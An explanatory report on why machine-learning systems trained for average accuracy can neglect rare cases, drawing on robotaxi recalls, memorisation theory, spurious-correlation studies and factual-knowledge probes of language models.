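# Artificial general intelligence and the neglect of rare cases: why generalisation can lose outliers and when that is dangerous

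## The worry and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work rather than at just one task. Developers build today's broad systems with machine learning, in which a program adjusts its own settings until it does well across a very large collection of examples. Doing well across the collection depends mostly on getting the common cases right. A long-standing worry is that such a system will miss rare cases, including some that matter a great deal.

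On 20 April 2026 an empty driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood swept the car into Salado Creek (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026).

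Slowing without stopping is a sensible response to nearly all the water a car meets on a fast road, because most of it is shallow and a car that stops in moving traffic risks being hit from behind. Earlier Waymo cars had stopped for small puddles, and SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) guessed that the newer behaviour was an overcorrection. Waymo left the cause of the defect blank on the regulator's form, so the filing does not settle whether the software learned the rule or engineers wrote it. The case therefore illustrates how a rule can suit common cases and fail in rare ones, but not how such a rule arises. It also shows that one bad rule can affect many vehicles, since Waymo put the number affected at 3,791 and the share with the defect at 100%.

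The general worry comes down to three claims:

1. Learning broad patterns loses some rare cases.
2. Some of the lost cases carry very high costs.
3. A general system acts in so many places that it will meet them.

There would be little to fear if training kept the rare cases, if losing them never did much harm, or if the system seldom met them.

Many of the rare cases that generalisation loses do no harm, so the danger is easy to overstate. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet again, after eleven incidents in about six weeks in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes. The company reported no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) presents those incidents alongside Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A fleet can be much safer than people on average and still handle some exceptions worse than almost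 any person would. California's regulator nevertheless judged the lane incursions an imminent hazard, because road crews work in closed lanes.

In a far worse crash in San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then the self-driving unit of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A careful driver pulls over after most minor collisions, but here the woman was under the car. It dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 mph before it stopped again, and she survived, according to Carrier Management (2024). Cruise estimated that without a software update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles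 (Los Angeles Times, *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian*, 2023).

A rare case can come up often when a system is used heavily. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to a company statement quoted in WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). If a situation arises once in a million trips, the fleet would encounter it about every two weeks on average, while a person making two trips a day would wait well over a thousand years. If a case has probability *p* on each occasion and the occasions are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* occasions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty once *n* is several times larger than 1/*p*.

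Chatbots reach many more people than taxis do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that came to more than a million people, as IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis* pointed out. OpenAI cautioned that such rare events are hard to count and that the estimate might change. Encouragingly, the company's figures also show that developers can recover at least some rare cases once they look for them. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated model met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version.

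### Terms

In this report, *generalisation* means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers also use the word for the process of extracting a rule from examples and for the resulting rule.

*Average-loss training*, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the model with the lowest mean error over the training data. In symbols, the developer looks for the settings θ that minimise

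L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of examples, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the error. Every example has the same weight, 1/n. A kind of case that makes up one hundred-thousandth of the data therefore has one hundred-thousandth of the say in the total, whatever a mistake on it would cost in the world, unless the developer builds that cost into the penalty.

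A *long tail* consists of the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of all cases. *Zipf's law* describes one common form, in which an item's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank. The tenth most common word in a language, for example, turns up about a tenth as often as the most common. If a million kinds of case followed the law exactly, the thousand most common would make up 52% of all cases. The other 999,000 kinds would make up 48%, although none of them would account for more than about one case in 14,000.

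*Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of cases in training and the mix in use. The classical mathematical theories of generalisation assume that the two mixes match, and Ilievski and colleagues note that in general no guarantees are available when they differ. Rarity and shift are separate problems that often occur together. A deep flood that is rare in training may be equally rare in use, in which case there is no shift, or it may be fairly common in the next city where Waymo opens. The company had been operating in San Antonio only since February 2026.

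*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term *artificial general intelligence* to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who suggested it as a book title in 2001. Definitions still vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Definitions like this measure breadth across abilities such as memory and reasoning, and a system could score well on every ability while failing on unusual cases within each. Burnell and colleagues warn that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system on the work it will actually do. The third claim depends less on where the threshold for AGI lies than on how widely people use the system.

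### Three meanings of "outlier"

An outlier is a data point far from the rest, and people use the word for three things that call for opposite treatment.

Some outliers are recording errors. If a thermometer in a temperate town logs 60 °C, the thermometer is broken, and a model that learned from the reading would be less accurate, so statisticians have good reasons to discard such points or limit their influence.

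Other outliers are correct observations of something rare. The same thermometer might log 41 °C on the hottest day in the town's history, and a filter that judged readings only by their distance from the average could discard this reading along with the faulty one. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists occasions when a driver should ignore a stop sign: a traffic officer is holding it upside down, or it is on an open gate, a shirt, the side of a bus or the raised arm of a toll booth. If the training data contain a few examples of such cases, a developer can at least give them more weight, which is the idea behind training for the worst case.

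The last group contains cases of a kind the system has never seen. Reweighting cannot help with these, because the data contains no examples of them. People meet such cases too, and often cope. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a first encounter with a rolling roadblock, in which a police car zigzags across every lane of a freeway to slow the traffic behind it. Hogan didn't know what it was but slowed down anyway. A Waymo car in the same position tried to overtake, briefly using the shoulder. It is not public whether Waymo's training data included rolling roadblocks, so the incident could belong to either of the last two groups. This uncertainty is typical, because a system that has seen too few examples can fail in exactly the same way as one that has seen none.

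### Where the worry comes from

Searches turn up no single founding text. The worry grew out of several lines of work whose authors had different targets in mind.

One of the oldest comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who worked in the 1990s with the psychologist Steven Pinker on how children learn the English past tense. They thought people handle irregular verbs by similarity to other verbs, but also have an abstract rule, "add -ed", that works on any verb. Pinker's example was a sentence in which Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev. People had no trouble with the past tense even though they had never met the verb before.

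Marcus then looked for the same ability in neural networks, the kind of learning program from which today's large models descend. In a 1998 experiment, which Marcus described to Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus trained small networks to repeat a number (given x, output x), using only even numbers in binary notation. The networks could then repeat some new even numbers, but they failed systematically on odd ones, because even numbers end in 0 in binary and no training example had required a final 1. Marcus concluded that such networks interpolate well between familiar examples but extrapolate badly beyond them.

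"Copy the number" and "copy everything but the last digit, then write 0" fit the even numbers equally well, and nothing in the data favours the rule a person would pick. The experiment tests cases of a kind absent from the data, so we learn rather little from it about cases that were present but too few to affect the learned rule.

Marcus later made the general argument in terms of outliers in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*. The central example is a crash with an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, explained that the driving system had no training pictures of a trailer in that position, whereas any person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus's remedy is an abstract rule (do not run into big things) that applies even to objects the system has never seen, and Marcus argues that neural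 networks have no good way of acquiring such rules. Marcus also predicted that the industry built on neural networks would collapse. It has not, and much larger models have answered part of the technical objection. But the claim about distance from the training data should be judged on its own evidence, separately from the prediction about the industry.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque, who came to the subject from the study of common sense, was more interested in how engineers fool themselves. A natural way to build an intelligent system is to handle the most common cases first, then the slightly less common ones, and to stop once it handles, say, 99.9% of cases. In *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), a book extract published in Nautilus, Levesque grants that this works for learning to walk or speak. But it can go badly wrong where there is a long tail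 of rare cases, which he illustrates with an imaginary set of a trillion numbers.

Almost all the numbers are tiny, but a thousand of them are around 100 trillion each, which is enough to bring the true average to 100,000. Someone who does not know this tries to estimate the average by drawing numbers at random. The first ten are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1. As the drawing goes on, the estimate develops like this:

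| Numbers drawn | Largest so far | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54 | 12 |
| 10 | 934 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 1,000 |
| 1 million | 10 billion | about 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | about 10,000 |
| 1 billion and one | 100 trillion | about 100,000 |

The average hardly moves between the millionth draw and the billionth, and then one more number multiplies it by ten. This doesn't take unusual luck. Each draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting one of the huge numbers, so a billion draws will miss all of them about 37% of the time.

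Levesque then treats each number as the death toll from one simulated year with a new technology, meant to replace something that kills 36,000 people a year. After a billion simulations, the technology appears to kill an average of 10,000 people a year, a great improvement. After one more simulation, the average appears to be 100,000. Levesque takes seriously the objection that nobody can live by the worst eventuality, since a comet might hit the Earth too, but this gives no guidance on how much of the tail is safe to ignore.

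The example is extreme, as Levesque says, and it assumes almost no limit on how bad a single event can be. Real harms usually have a limit, since a car crash, for example, can kill only so many people. For most systems, the tail matters because it contains so many different kinds of failure, as the essay *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* argues. Its example is a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new kind of failure. By the essay's count, that gives 100⁶, or a trillion, possible failures. (Counting each set of six only once gives about 1.2 billion.) With either count, fixing failures as they occur would barely reduce the total. One reader objected that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely, and that the mistakes these cars actually make tend to be simple, such as taking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding it. Only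 failure records from real systems can settle this disagreement.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, has a section on "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for very rare events with very large effects. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that more data had not solved the problem, since driving models trained on petabytes of road data still failed in unusual scenes. They also argued that matching human performance would not be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had shown how badly groups of people cope with extreme events. Future AI systems would also work in larger and more tightly connected settings, where feedback can make extremes more extreme. Their proposals included stress tests built from simulated rare events, and models that keep adapting after release.

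The paper's leading example was the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and, by the paper's figure, wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can do great damage in conditions their designers did not plan for. It is weaker evidence for the first claim, because a trading program can overreact without having learned anything from data.

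The most direct challenge to the worry disputes that first claim. In the discussion under *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a reader argued that a system good at generalising would also handle the long tail well, or would at least learn quickly as it met rare cases, much as a person can take on a new job from a short explanation and make few mistakes. If so, greater generality would fix the neglect of rare cases rather than cause it. The reader allowed one exception, in which a system generalises well in what it can do but poorly in its grasp of what people want from it.

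## How training for average accuracy neglects rare cases

Whether better generalisation would cure the neglect of rare cases depends on the cause, and there are at least four possibilities. Common cases can outweigh rare ones in the average. Storing an exception can take more bits than it saves. The data may contain only one example of some kind of case, which is too little to show whether the kind is worth learning. And a network can answer every rare training example correctly in a way that fails on new ones.

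It helps to know why a network neglects rare cases, because the remedies for different causes can conflict. For instance, penalising complexity can stop a network from keeping a bad rule by memorising its exceptions, but it can also make the network lose useful examples that occur only once in the data.

### Weight in the average

Suppose that 99% of cases follow the rule y = x and 1% follow y = −x. In both groups the input x has mean 0 and variance 1. The model has a single setting, the slope w, and predicts wx. Its mean squared error is then (1 − w)² on the majority and (1 + w)² on the minority, so the average loss is

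L(w) = 0.99(1 − w)² + 0.01(1 + w)²

The derivative is 2w − 1.96, which is zero at w = 0.98. At that slope, the squared error is 0.02² = 0.0004 for the majority and 1.98², or about 3.92, for the minority. Always answering 0 would give the minority a squared error of only 1, so the trained model's error on these cases is almost four times as large.

The overall score does not show this problem. The average error is 0.0396 and y has a variance of 1, so the model explains 96% of the variation. The minority's examples moved the slope only from 1 to 0.98, which reduced their own error only from 4 to 3.92. If the minority's share is p, the best slope is 1 − 2p, the average error is 4p(1 − p) and the minority's error is 4(1 − p)². As the group gets rarer, the overall score improves while the group's own error rises towards 4. More data in the same proportions would not help, because the best slope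 depends only on p.

The conflict disappears if the model can see something that marks the minority. Let g be 1 for majority cases and −1 for minority cases. A model that predicts gx is right every time. In effect it has two slopes, w₁ and w₂, and the average loss becomes

0.99(1 − w₁)² + 0.01(1 + w₂)²

Each term can now reach zero without affecting the other, so the 99-to-1 weighting no longer matters. The model must also be flexible enough to use the marker. If it could only add a multiple of g to its answer, predicting wx + vg, the best slope would still be 0.98, because the groups differ in slope and not in average level.

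Many rare cases contain a feature that distinguishes them from common ones. For example, a photograph of a stop sign on the side of a bus also shows the bus, so a flexible model can treat it differently without becoming less accurate on ordinary stop signs. It is harder for a model to satisfy two people who want opposite answers to the same question, because the wording doesn't indicate which answer each person wants.

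Even with a marker, a group's weight in the average affects how fast the model learns its rule. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each setting in proportion to its effect on the average loss. If both slopes start at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the error in the majority's slope halves about every 3 steps, while the error in the minority's slope takes about 346 steps to halve. After 50 steps, the majority's slope is almost 1, but the minority's has moved only a tenth of the way to −1. A developer who stops training when the overall score levels off could do so long before the model has learned the minority's rule.

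### The price of an exception

A model that treats a rare group separately is more complicated than one that does not. The *minimum description length* principle weighs the extra complication against the errors it prevents. In the two-part version that *Seqret* (2025), a paper on finding rules in sequences of events, sets out, the best model M of the data D is the one that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M)

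where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number it takes to describe the data with the model's help.

Suppose listing an exception takes 20 bits, about what it takes to pick out one item from a million. If the exception isn't listed, each occurrence takes 5 extra bits to describe, because the general rule gives the true answer only 1/32 of the probability it would have if the exception were listed. Leaving out an exception that occurs k times therefore adds 5k bits, so listing it saves bits only if it occurs more than four times.

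*Unsupervised Language Acquisition* gives the example of the unspaced string "themanonthemoon", which three vocabularies describe in 42, 40 and 48 bits. The vocabulary that needs only 40 bits stores "the" as a word, which saves bits because the string contains it twice.

Researchers have used the same reasoning to explain how children learn exceptions in grammar. English speakers shorten "going to" before a verb ("I'm gonna leave") but not before a place ("I'm gonna the shop"). A grammar that allows the short form everywhere is simpler to state, but it uses extra bits to record which form was chosen before a place, where speakers only ever use the full one. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) compares the bits needed to state the restriction with the bits it saves each time the phrase occurs. With little speech to learn from, the simpler, incorrect grammar gives the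 shorter total description. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) describes the same turning point, after which there is enough speech for the restriction to save more bits than it adds.

Because the threshold is a count and not a share, a bigger dataset makes more exceptions worth storing. Take a million kinds of case that follow Zipf's law, and suppose that each needs its own 20-bit entry and occurs as often as its frequency predicts:

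| Training examples | Kinds worth storing | Share of all cases that belong to the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 17,000 | 28% |
| 10 million | about 174,000 | 12% |
| 100 million | all 1 million | 0% |

More data therefore helps here, although it did not help with the single slope. But the five bits measure only how badly the rule predicted the answer. They are the same whether the error results in a misspelled name or a car driving into a flood, so even a deadly exception is left out of the model if it occurs only three times in training.

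Developers do not train neural networks by counting bits, so how far the principle applies to these networks is an empirical question. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) that no system can generalise without favouring some patterns over others before it sees any data. In Marcus's experiment with even numbers, for example, two rules fitted the training data equally well. People tend to choose the simplest rule that fits.

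The evidence that networks have a similar bias is preliminary. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that in wide networks a disproportionate share of the possible settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. They leave open whether this amounts to a bias towards short programs in general, and what it means for the training methods people use.

Many developers add an explicit penalty on complexity, called *regularisation*, to the training loss. The network then fits an odd example only if the fall in error outweighs the rise in the penalty. The figures of 20 and 5 bits are made up, but strengthening regularisation does increase the fall in error needed to fit each exception.

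### What a single example cannot show

With those lengths, the description-length rule would discard every exception that occurs only once. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that discarding such examples can substantially reduce even average accuracy.

The proof divides all cases into N kinds, or subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. All cases of the same kind have the same correct label. A random draw decides how common each kind is, so the learning algorithm has no advance information about which kinds are common. It receives n examples and must label new cases. For many kinds, it cannot work out the label from examples of other kinds.

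When a kind of case occurs exactly once in the training data, that single example doesn't show whether the kind is worth learning. The kind may make up about 1/n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples, and then it will come up again and is worth learning. Or it may be so rare that it will practically never come up again, and then learning it gains nothing.

In one of Feldman's illustrations, n is the number of training examples. Half of all cases come from kinds with a frequency of 1/n, which are useful to learn, and the other half come from a vast number of kinds with a frequency of 1/n². About 27% of the examples that occur once then belong to the useful kinds. An algorithm given the frequencies could ignore the other 73% with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the frequencies, it can keep all the useful examples only by keeping the useless ones too.

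The theorem puts a number on the cost of not doing so. In its simplest form it states that

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a kind and E is the average over the possible frequencies. The chance that a kind turns up exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. τ is therefore the frequency we should expect a kind to have, given that we have seen it once.

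Feldman works out the case of 50,000 kinds of example, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind, and each one that the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error rate, where n is the number of training examples. If there are ten equally common labels, a model that guesses on these examples gets nine in ten of them wrong and loses 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The lowest possible error is about 15%, because even the best algorithm can only guess at kinds that never appear in the training data. Not fitting the lone examples raises the error to about 22%. With only two labels, the loss is about 4 points on top of a minimum of 8.5%.

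Fitting a lone example usually requires memorisation, which means getting a training example right only because that example was in the training data. Feldman defines the memorisation score of example i as

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training on all the data) − P(correct on i after training on the data without i)

If a network labels a photograph correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and 10% of runs that leave it out, the photograph's memorisation score is 0.85. The average score over many datasets and all their examples equals the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. When Feldman wrote, deep networks typically reached 95–100% accuracy on training data but often only 50–80% on new data, so they must have memorised a great deal. Memorisation differs from overfitting, in which further training makes a model worse on new data. In their review *SoK*,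 Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) distinguish the two and note that memorisation usually begins first.

Feldman's theorem implies that a model trained on long-tailed data has to keep its outliers to reach the lowest average error, including many that turn out to be useless. Each rare kind has almost no weight in the average, but together they have enough that keeping them lowers the average loss. This is nearly the opposite of the simplest form of the worry about AGI, that learning to generalise means throwing outliers away.

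A good model even has to memorise some mislabelled examples, because when an example is the only one of its kind, its recorded label is usually still the best guess. When there are many examples of the same kind, the others reveal the mistake, and memorising the wrong label can do harm.

The theorem has limits. If every kind of example is either much more common or much rarer than 1/n, ignoring lone examples barely lowers average accuracy. The theorem also assumes that getting one example right makes the model more likely to get others of the same kind right. Feldman proves this for some linear classifiers and gives reasons to expect it of neural networks, but it is not guaranteed.

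Real systems may still lose outliers they should keep. Regularisation, model compression and privacy-preserving training all limit memorisation, and this tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups. Suppose two groups each contain 5,000 kinds of case with ten possible labels, and the training data includes 50,000 examples from one group and 10,000 from the other. By Feldman's calculation, capping the memorisation score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller. A developer who compresses a model and checks only its average accuracy would miss most of that difference.

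### Experiments on memorisation

Zheng and Jiang (2022) tested the theory on text in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*. They estimated how strongly a small language model memorised each training example in three tasks, including judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. The most-memorised reviews were unusual. Positive phrases made up 36% of the most-memorised tenth of negative reviews, compared with 23% of negative reviews in general. In all three tasks, removing the most-memorised examples lowered accuracy on new text more than removing random examples did.

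Removing examples also removes whatever general information they contain, so a more direct test is to keep the data and suppress the memorisation. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each training image an extra, random label and attached a small classifier to predict it from the network's internal features. Random labels follow no pattern, so the classifier can succeed only if the features identify individual images. In one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The researchers then penalised the network for features that made these predictions possible.

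The effect of suppressing memorisation depended on the data. It raised accuracy on new images by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, on the full ImageNet collection, but lowered it on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection. It did not help on small subsets of ImageNet, although the network memorised more there. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, it left the network unable to recognise the classes with few training images. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation hinders the network when the data covers each kind of case well, and helps when coverage is thin.

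That fits Feldman's theory, and the long-tailed result is the most relevant to rare cases. The 1.5-point gain is less clear-cut because the penalty applied only to the network's last layer, and some of the memorisation moved to earlier layers. When the researchers penalised every layer, memorisation fell throughout the network, but accuracy on new images did not improve.

### Rare parts in new combinations

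Feldman's theory explains why a model should remember a rare example to recognise similar cases later. But many unfamiliar situations are new combinations of things that occurred separately in training. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) showed in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorisation can help with these too.

Their mathematical model is linear, and using it is like working out the prices of individual items from shop receipts that list only the items bought and the total. Most receipts contain only common items, and these are enough to work out all the common prices. If another receipt contains common items and one rare item, subtracting the common prices from the total gives the rare price, even though the item appears only once. Two rare prices found this way can be used to predict the total for a receipt that contains both items, even if no earlier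 receipt did. The method requires that rare items seldom appear together in the training data (the earlier receipts), which Zhou and colleagues prove is likely when item frequencies fall off steeply enough. If the totals are noisy, the error grows with the number of rare items on the new receipt.

They then tried neural networks. Each training example consisted of three images, mostly handwritten digits, and the task was to predict the sum of their values. The researchers also gave values to ten characters from other alphabets and put each into the training data exactly once. The test examples each contained two of these characters. The table gives the loss on the test for four designs, with and without heavy weight decay, a common form of regularisation:

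| How the network handles the three images | No weight decay | Heavy weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each one separately and adds the scores | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, then combines them with one layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, then combines them with two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes all three from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Weight decay barely changed the training loss, which stayed below 0.06, but it made the first three designs about 5 to 16 times worse on the new combinations. A developer watching the training loss would have seen little sign of trouble. The fourth design failed with or without weight decay, so memorising the rare parts is not enough if the network cannot combine them.

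The test reused the same ten drawings, so it measured whether the networks could recombine rare items, not whether they could recognise new drawings of them. In a related experiment, the rare item was the digit 9 and every test image was new to the network. The three designs that process images separately did well in that experiment too. The networks were small and the task was artificial. Zhou and colleagues also warn that memorisation can hurt when a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to occur with something irrelevant.

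### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds for most training examples but not for the rare ones. Feldman's theorem relies on a link between getting rare training examples right and getting new cases of the same kind right. A spurious correlation can break that link, so that a network gets every rare training example right and still fails on the new cases.

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies this using two sets of images. In one, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In the other, a set of portraits, hair colour is correlated with gender. A network can classify most of the bird pictures correctly from the background, but that rule fails on a waterbird standing on land.

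The researchers used *reweighting*, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that rare groups have the same total weight as common ones. Small models trained this way did fairly well even on the group where they made the most errors. Larger models had lower average error but higher error on their worst group. The largest models were *overparameterised*, meaning they had more than enough settings to fit every training example. They made no mistakes on the rare examples in their training data but many on new rare examples.

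The same thing happened with artificial data, which made it possible to study the cause. The dataset had 3,000 examples, and a misleading feature pointed to the right label in 90% of them. The best small model had an error rate of 28.5% on the worst group, while very large models had an error rate of about 55%, which is worse than random guessing.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting the examples a model must memorise under each rule. Suppose the true feature is noisy and gives the wrong answer for one example in six. To fit all 3,000 examples, a model that relies on the true feature must memorise about 500, while one that relies on the misleading feature must memorise only the 300 where that feature is wrong. If training favours the solution with less to memorise, the model will rely on the misleading feature. A small model cannot memorise the 300 exceptions, and reweighting increases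 the loss from errors on them, so the true feature gives it a lower loss.

In a simplified linear version of the problem, they proved that training does favour less memorisation. When a linear classifier can fit every example, gradient descent on the usual loss moves towards the *max-margin* solution, which leaves the widest gap between the two labels. This is equivalent to finding the settings with the smallest sum of squares that fit every example with a fixed margin. Each memorised example adds to that sum, so it grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier relies on the misleading feature, and with the total number of examples if it relies on the noisy true feature.

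This also explains why reweighting stops working. Once a model gets every training example right, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. Giving some examples ten times the weight changes how quickly that happens, but in the linear version training still ends at the same max-margin solution. Under the conditions of the main theorem, which include a majority of at least 99.95%, a large enough model gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong. In a comparable setting, a model without spare features for memorising gets less than a quarter of the worst group wrong.

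If this explanation is right, making a model larger should do no harm once either the imbalance or the misleading feature is removed, and tests on artificial data supported this. When the groups were equal in size, the largest models did better on the worst group than any small model. When the researchers replaced the misleading feature with noise, a large model again did best.

They also discarded majority examples at random until all the groups were the same size. This left only 3.4% of the portraits and 4.6% of the bird pictures, but larger models then improved on the worst group as well as on average. With fewer majority examples, a model that relies on the true feature has less to memorise. In a general system, this remedy could worsen performance on other rare cases, because by Feldman's argument the discarded examples would include rare kinds of their own.

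Without reweighting, models of every size in the study did badly on the worst group, so the study does not show that large models neglect rare groups more than small ones do. Reweighting helped larger models less. The networks were small by current standards, and none had the broad training of today's general systems.

### Telling the causes apart

A developer can narrow down why a model does poorly on rare cases by comparing its accuracy on rare training examples with its accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

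| Rare training examples | New examples of the same kind | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Common cases outvote them | Give the rare group more weight. Its error should fall while the error on common cases rises. A feature that marks the group should remove the conflict. |
| Wrong | Wrong | The exception costs too much to store | Weaken the regularisation or add more examples of the same kind. The group's error should fall with little effect on common cases. |
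| Right | Wrong | A spurious correlation | See whether the wrong answers are the ones that the misleading feature would give. |
| None in the data | Wrong | The data missed this kind of case | Collect examples, or test whether the model can handle the parts separately. |

More than one cause can operate at once. A model may also fail on new examples because it had too few training examples to learn the right rule.

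If a model gets a rare training example wrong, the label may be at fault. Usynin and colleagues point out that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones look alike during training, as Feldman's argument would suggest. Outside Feldman's simplified setting, there may be ways to tell them apart. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a proposal to compare several separately trained models, which tend to agree on valid rare examples and disagree on mislabelled ones. Li, Luo and colleagues, who wrote the survey, also warn against treating rare classes, unusual members of common classes and noise as one problem, because a method that suppresses noise can discard the unusual members too.

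## Judging whether a larger, more general model keeps the rare cases

Progress towards AGI should by itself reduce the neglect of rare cases, but not eliminate it. Which cases a model still neglects depends on whether it can work them out by reasoning or has to remember them.

A driver who understands what stop signs are for can work out that a picture of one on the side of a bus doesn't apply, but nobody can work out the year a small museum opened by intelligence alone. Many cases require both reasoning and specific knowledge. Ordinary physics implies that deep, fast water can carry a car away, but which dip in which road floods first is a local fact that someone has to know.

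*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests both kinds with programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some were for code that theory rules out (the textbook example is a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop). Others were for code that uses a nonexistent software package with a plausible name. A model can reason that the first kind of request is impossible, but to recognise the second it has to know which packages exist. The group of smallest models made something up on 84% of the theoretical requests, compared with 32% for the group of largest models. On the two most plausible kinds of package, the largest models still made something up 85% of the time.

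Those groups differ in more than size. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The larger one did slightly better on the theoretical requests (26% against 30% for the smaller one) and no better on the plausible inventions (80% against 79%). This is the same pattern as across the groups, but much weaker, so training methods may explain much of the improvement in the groups of larger models.

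### Facts a model has to remember

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026, later revised), Li asked language models 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Typical hard questions ask when a bridge opened or what a little-cited computer scientist works on. Li sorted the questions using six reference models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model can answer it and the second cannot. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six could answer.

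Li then compared 93 open models, which had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable settings of a network). The share of correct answers, A, rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, N:

A ≈ 0.159 × log₁₀ N + constant

This line accounts for 91% of the variation between models (R² = 0.91). A model ten times as large answers about 16 percentage points more of the questions, and gaining 10 points takes a model about four times as large. A tenfold increase added about 30 points in the fourth tier but only 2 in the seventh, where even the best models answered just 22–28% of the questions.

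Newer models did not seem to store facts more efficiently. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy for a given model size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval reaches 0.33, so a gain of up to 4 points a year remains possible. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that rewards reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month for a given model size.

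The study has weaknesses. The sorting favours large models because Li used larger models to define the harder tiers and dropped the 15% or so of questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) repeated the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They judged 9.4% of the questions ambiguous or wrong and found that the scoring code didn't match the paper. Li had also used the fitted line to guess the sizes of closed models, and correcting both problems cut the guess for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted that such guesses were unreliable, and the revised version has simpler scoring and fewer faulty questions. The lack of improvement over time held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, including one that left out the open reference models.

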